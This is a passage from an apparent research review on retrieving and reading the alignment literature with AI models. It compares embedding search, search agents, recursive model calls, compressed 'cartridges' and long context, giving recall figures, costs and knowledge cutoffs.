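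With Google's embedding model, recall on central questions rises from 38% in the top 20 results to 62% in the top 100. A hundred abstracts of 250 tokens each total 25,000 tokens, while a hundred full papers total 1.5 million. A system with a small token budget should therefore read many abstracts before it opens any paper.

Many of the remaining misses occurred because the papers that authors credited were no more similar to the question than related papers they had rejected. In one project, researchers wanted to know why classifier-free guidance improves AI-generated images. They found that its effect depends on the difference between two covariance matrices, which describe how features of the data vary together. They then searched for work on such differences and found a 2018 *Nature Communications* paper on comparing datasets. That paper has little in common with their original question,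 and they could search for it only after working out part of the answer.

An alignment collection should be easier to search than this benchmark, because it has thousands of papers instead of 190,000. But almost half of the papers that authors credited came from outside their project's subject area. If alignment research is similar, even a complete collection of alignment writing would lack many useful papers.

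### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent can search, read the results, and try again with better terms. Kim and colleagues compared several agents with embedding search alone. Recall here is the share of credited papers in the top 20, and a tool call is one search, reading step or command:

| Method | Recall, central questions | Recall, subfield questions | Tool calls | Cost per question | Median time |
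|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Embedding search alone (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) | 37% | 51% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 with word search | 6% | 9% | 20.3 | $0.37 | 22 s |
| GPT-4.1 with embedding search | 37% | 43% | 5.8 | $0.05 | 25 s |
| o3 as a deep research agent | 33% | 38% | 14.3 | $0.39 | 60 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with word search | 52% | 48% | 19.3 | $1.14 | 139 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with embedding search | 51% | 49% | 13.9 | $1.32 | 88 s |
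| Claude Fable 5.1 as a deep research agent | 53% | 50% | 22.7 | $1.39 | 146 s |

The older models gained nothing from repeated searching. Fable 5.1 did better on central questions, but its training data may include the finished papers, which cite most of the right answers.

The costs also show how little these agents read. Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens, so $1.39 pays for at most 139,000 tokens of new text. That is less than the 200,000-token budget, which would cost $2.

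When Kim and colleagues let a GPT-4.1 agent read beyond the abstracts, its recall changed by at most four percentage points. The agent struggled to find the right papers in the first place. Of the credited papers that embedding search ranked below the top 100, the agent ranked only 4% in its own top 20.

Agents do worst when they need a complete list. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), the best agent found 40.5% of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25 of them, but only 27.8% when there were 151 to 200. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares agents' results with the papers that experts cited on a topic. The best of seven deep research agents found 20.9% of these papers, and the best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25.1%. The newer agents improved mainly by listing more papers, so a larger share of their results were papers the experts hadn't cited. Some of those may still be useful, because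 experts also leave out relevant papers.

But a research project doesn't always need a complete list. In the August 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote a shared survey of earlier work. One covered general methods of safety training, another covered methods for the particular failure, such as sycophancy, a third covered why the failure arises and how to measure it, and the fourth covered recent work in neighbouring areas. For every method, they wrote a short guide with the main idea, the training objective, the conditions under which it should help, and instructions for repeating it. To avoid duplicates, they read the existing entries before adding new ones.

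Five research agents then used the survey while proposing and testing training methods. They could also search the web and add their own entries. Each attempt began with an empty context window and a memory file of what the agent had already tried, so no agent needed the whole literature in its window.

The survey seems to have been worth the effort. In a test on sycophancy, the agents' best method closed 29.4% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score with the survey, and 20.7% without it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference, perhaps because the survey already contained what the agents needed. But Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once, so chance could explain some or all of the 8.7-point difference between having the survey and not having it.

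### Recursive calls

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) treats the text as data for a program. The main model receives the text's length and a short sample rather than the full text, and writes code to examine the rest. The code can split the text into pieces, send each piece to another model call, and store the answers for further processing. The main model receives only short extracts of the results, so its context window doesn't fill up.

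A researcher might ask which alignment proposals later writers have refuted. The main model could write a loop that has a small model read each document and list the proposals criticized there. The main model could then group the answers by proposal and use another round of calls to check whether each criticism succeeds. The first round would cost about $10 for 100 million tokens, the same as any other full pass with the small model.

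Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the other calls. One test asks questions about 1,000 documents, which together run to between 6 and 11 million tokens. Another uses *Oolong*, where the answer depends on almost every entry, and a third asks about pairs of entries. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per question where available:

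| Method | 1,000 documents | *Oolong* | Pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Agent with keyword search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| OpenCode, with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive calls, one level | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive calls, three levels | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

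For questions about a few documents among many, recursion wasn't necessary. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored highest with the text stored in a file. Recursive calls made a large difference only when the model had to compare every pair, a task on which compaction failed almost completely. The pairs test used only 32,000 tokens, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would compare thousands of papers.

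Recursive calls with one level cost $0.99 on average on the 1,000 documents, while sending all the text through GPT-5-mini once would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the system probably skipped some of the text. Zhang and colleagues observed that models often use prior knowledge to narrow the search. In the alignment literature, a program that keeps only texts containing the words "deceptive alignment" would discard an older post that uses the term "treacherous turn" for a similar danger.

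Costs are also hard to predict. Most runs were cheap, but a few where the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. More levels of calls can make this worse. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that a second level lowered accuracy and could raise the running time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy on *Oolong* drop from 48 to 26 when they gave Qwen3-Coder a second level, and blamed its frequent programming errors. GPT-5 made fewer errors and improved with more levels, so newer models may benefit too.

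### Compressed stored representations

A document can be shortened into a form other than text. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keys and values that a model stores for a text with a much smaller trained set, called a cartridge.

To make a cartridge, a model generates questions about sections of the text and answers them with the relevant section in its context window. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model predicts nearly the same answers with only the cartridge as it did with the text. The model's weights don't change. Training a cartridge only to predict the text's next token let the model recite the text perfectly but made it worse at answering other questions about the text.

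On texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, cartridges matched the quality of ordinary reading with 38.6 times less memory. The longest text was a textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers. The whole book did not fit in the model's context window, but the model translated better with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also reported that separately trained cartridges could work together. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) found that this failed with 20 patient records. The model answered 73.6% of questions correctly with only the right cartridge loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, when guessing would get 20%. Training the cartridges together raised accuracy with all 20 loaded to 77.8%. A growing literature would therefore probably need repeated training, since each new paper's cartridge has to work alongside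 the others.

Compression harms some kinds of text more than others. At 100 times compression, scores on research papers fell only from 56.7 to 53.1, although the model may have known some of the papers from training. Scores on financial reports full of tables fell from 66.8 to 23.0. Scores on alignment papers with many numerical results might also fall a lot.

A literature of 100 million tokens, compressed by a factor of 100, would take up as much of the context window as one million tokens of text. The cartridges would need about 148 GB of storage for the small model that Hardalov and colleagues used. They ran that model with a window of about 32,000 tokens, so the compressed literature would fill more than 30 windows, and a search program would have to choose which cartridges to load.

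Even so, a cartridge represents a whole document, while an ordinary search returns a passage. On the patient records, search with cartridges matched the best accuracy of search with text while using 2,673 tokens instead of 9,860. Text was slightly better on technical support questions, probably because they required exact wording. A question about how an author defines "corrigibility" would also require exact wording. Users also can't train cartridges for a closed model such as Fable 5.2 unless its developer offers this, because training requires access to the model's internal calculations.

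### How many documents does a question need?

The strongest evidence for reading only a little comes from *You don't need long context*. In its experiments, models received long inputs as files and opened the parts they wanted, usually with room for no more than 16,000 to 50,000 tokens at a time. Across seven benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher this way than when given the full input, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher. The estimated cost was 4 to 233 times lower. The models read about the same amount however long the documents were, which suggests that most of the text was irrelevant to the questions.

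Some of these inputs were longer than Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens, which may explain the largest gains. The benchmarks also consist of questions whose answers someone already knows. The paper doesn't rule out that some tasks benefit from a long context. According to the review *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long contexts work better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when only a few passages matter.

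People who doubt that search is enough can point to the credited papers that agents failed to find. A researcher with a new idea may want to know whether anyone has already refuted it. If the refutation is in an old post where the idea has another name, the researcher doesn't know which words to search for and may not suspect that the post exists. When a search finds nothing, the researcher can't tell whether nobody has written about the idea or the search missed it.

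Kim and colleagues tested whether models can recognize a useful paper separately from whether search can find it. They gave models the 20 best search results and asked them to rank these by usefulness. Claude Fable placed 31% of the credited papers for central questions in its top five. When the researchers replaced irrelevant results with the credited papers that search had missed, the share rose to 60%. Models can therefore recognize many useful papers that search doesn't find, which is a good reason to show them a record of every document. But with 160 candidates instead of 20, the share with the missing papers added was only 47%. A list of 4,000 records would be 25 times longer than that, and nobody seems to have tested one.

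A few documents are usually enough to answer a question about a known method or result. There is a much stronger case for reading broadly to find out whether an idea is new or what the best objection to it is. Alignment researchers ask both kinds of question, and the second kind is especially hard to answer by search because they use terms inconsistently.

*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) calls the extra cost of giving a model more of the evidence a "token tax". With Fable 5.2, reading 200,000 tokens costs $1.60, and a full pass through 100 million costs $800, or 500 times as much. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a compromise in which a system searches first and reads everything only if it has to. If one question in 100 needed a full pass, the average cost per question would be $9.60. It is hard to tell which questions need one, because the system has to detect that its search has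 missed something.

### What a recently trained model still needs

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends. The cutoff is June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and o3, February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. A recent model may therefore have seen most of the alignment literature during training.

Newer models also recall much more of the research literature. Kim and colleagues gave models the title and abstract of a finished paper and asked them to name the earlier work that had inspired it, without search. GPT-4.1 named 12 to 14% of the credited papers in its top 20, and Fable 5.1 named 54 to 55%. Embedding search found 35 to 41% for the same projects, but it was given only the original research question, so the comparison favours the models. The finished papers' reference lists may also have been in Fable 5.1's training data.

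The writing that a model with a June cutoff certainly hasn't seen is much shorter than the whole literature. At the 2026 rate of about 56 million tokens of alignment papers a year, about 23 million tokens, or roughly 1,570 papers, came out from July through November. If the rest of the broad literature grows by 12% a year, it added another 7 million. Reading these 30 million tokens once would cost about $240 at Fable 5.2's price. A 250-token record for each new alignment paper would come to about 390,000 tokens and cost $3.14 to read. The records would fit in one context window, with room for about 40 full papers.

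But a cutoff date shows only what the training data could have included. A model may not be able to reproduce an objection that appeared once in a 2019 comment. It also needs the original text to quote an author or check a number. Researchers could measure these gaps by drawing a random sample of older documents and asking the model, without tools, for each one's main claim and the best objection to it. If it failed mostly on comments and obscure posts, those would be the older texts most worth supplying.

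A model's learned knowledge also helps it search. Fable 5.1 probably did so much better than GPT-4.1 with word search because it had learned which names and terms to look for. This helps less with ideas that few people have written about. Even with a survey of earlier work and access to the web, Chen and colleagues' agents mostly followed the dominant approach in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach the researchers trace to a 2023 paper.
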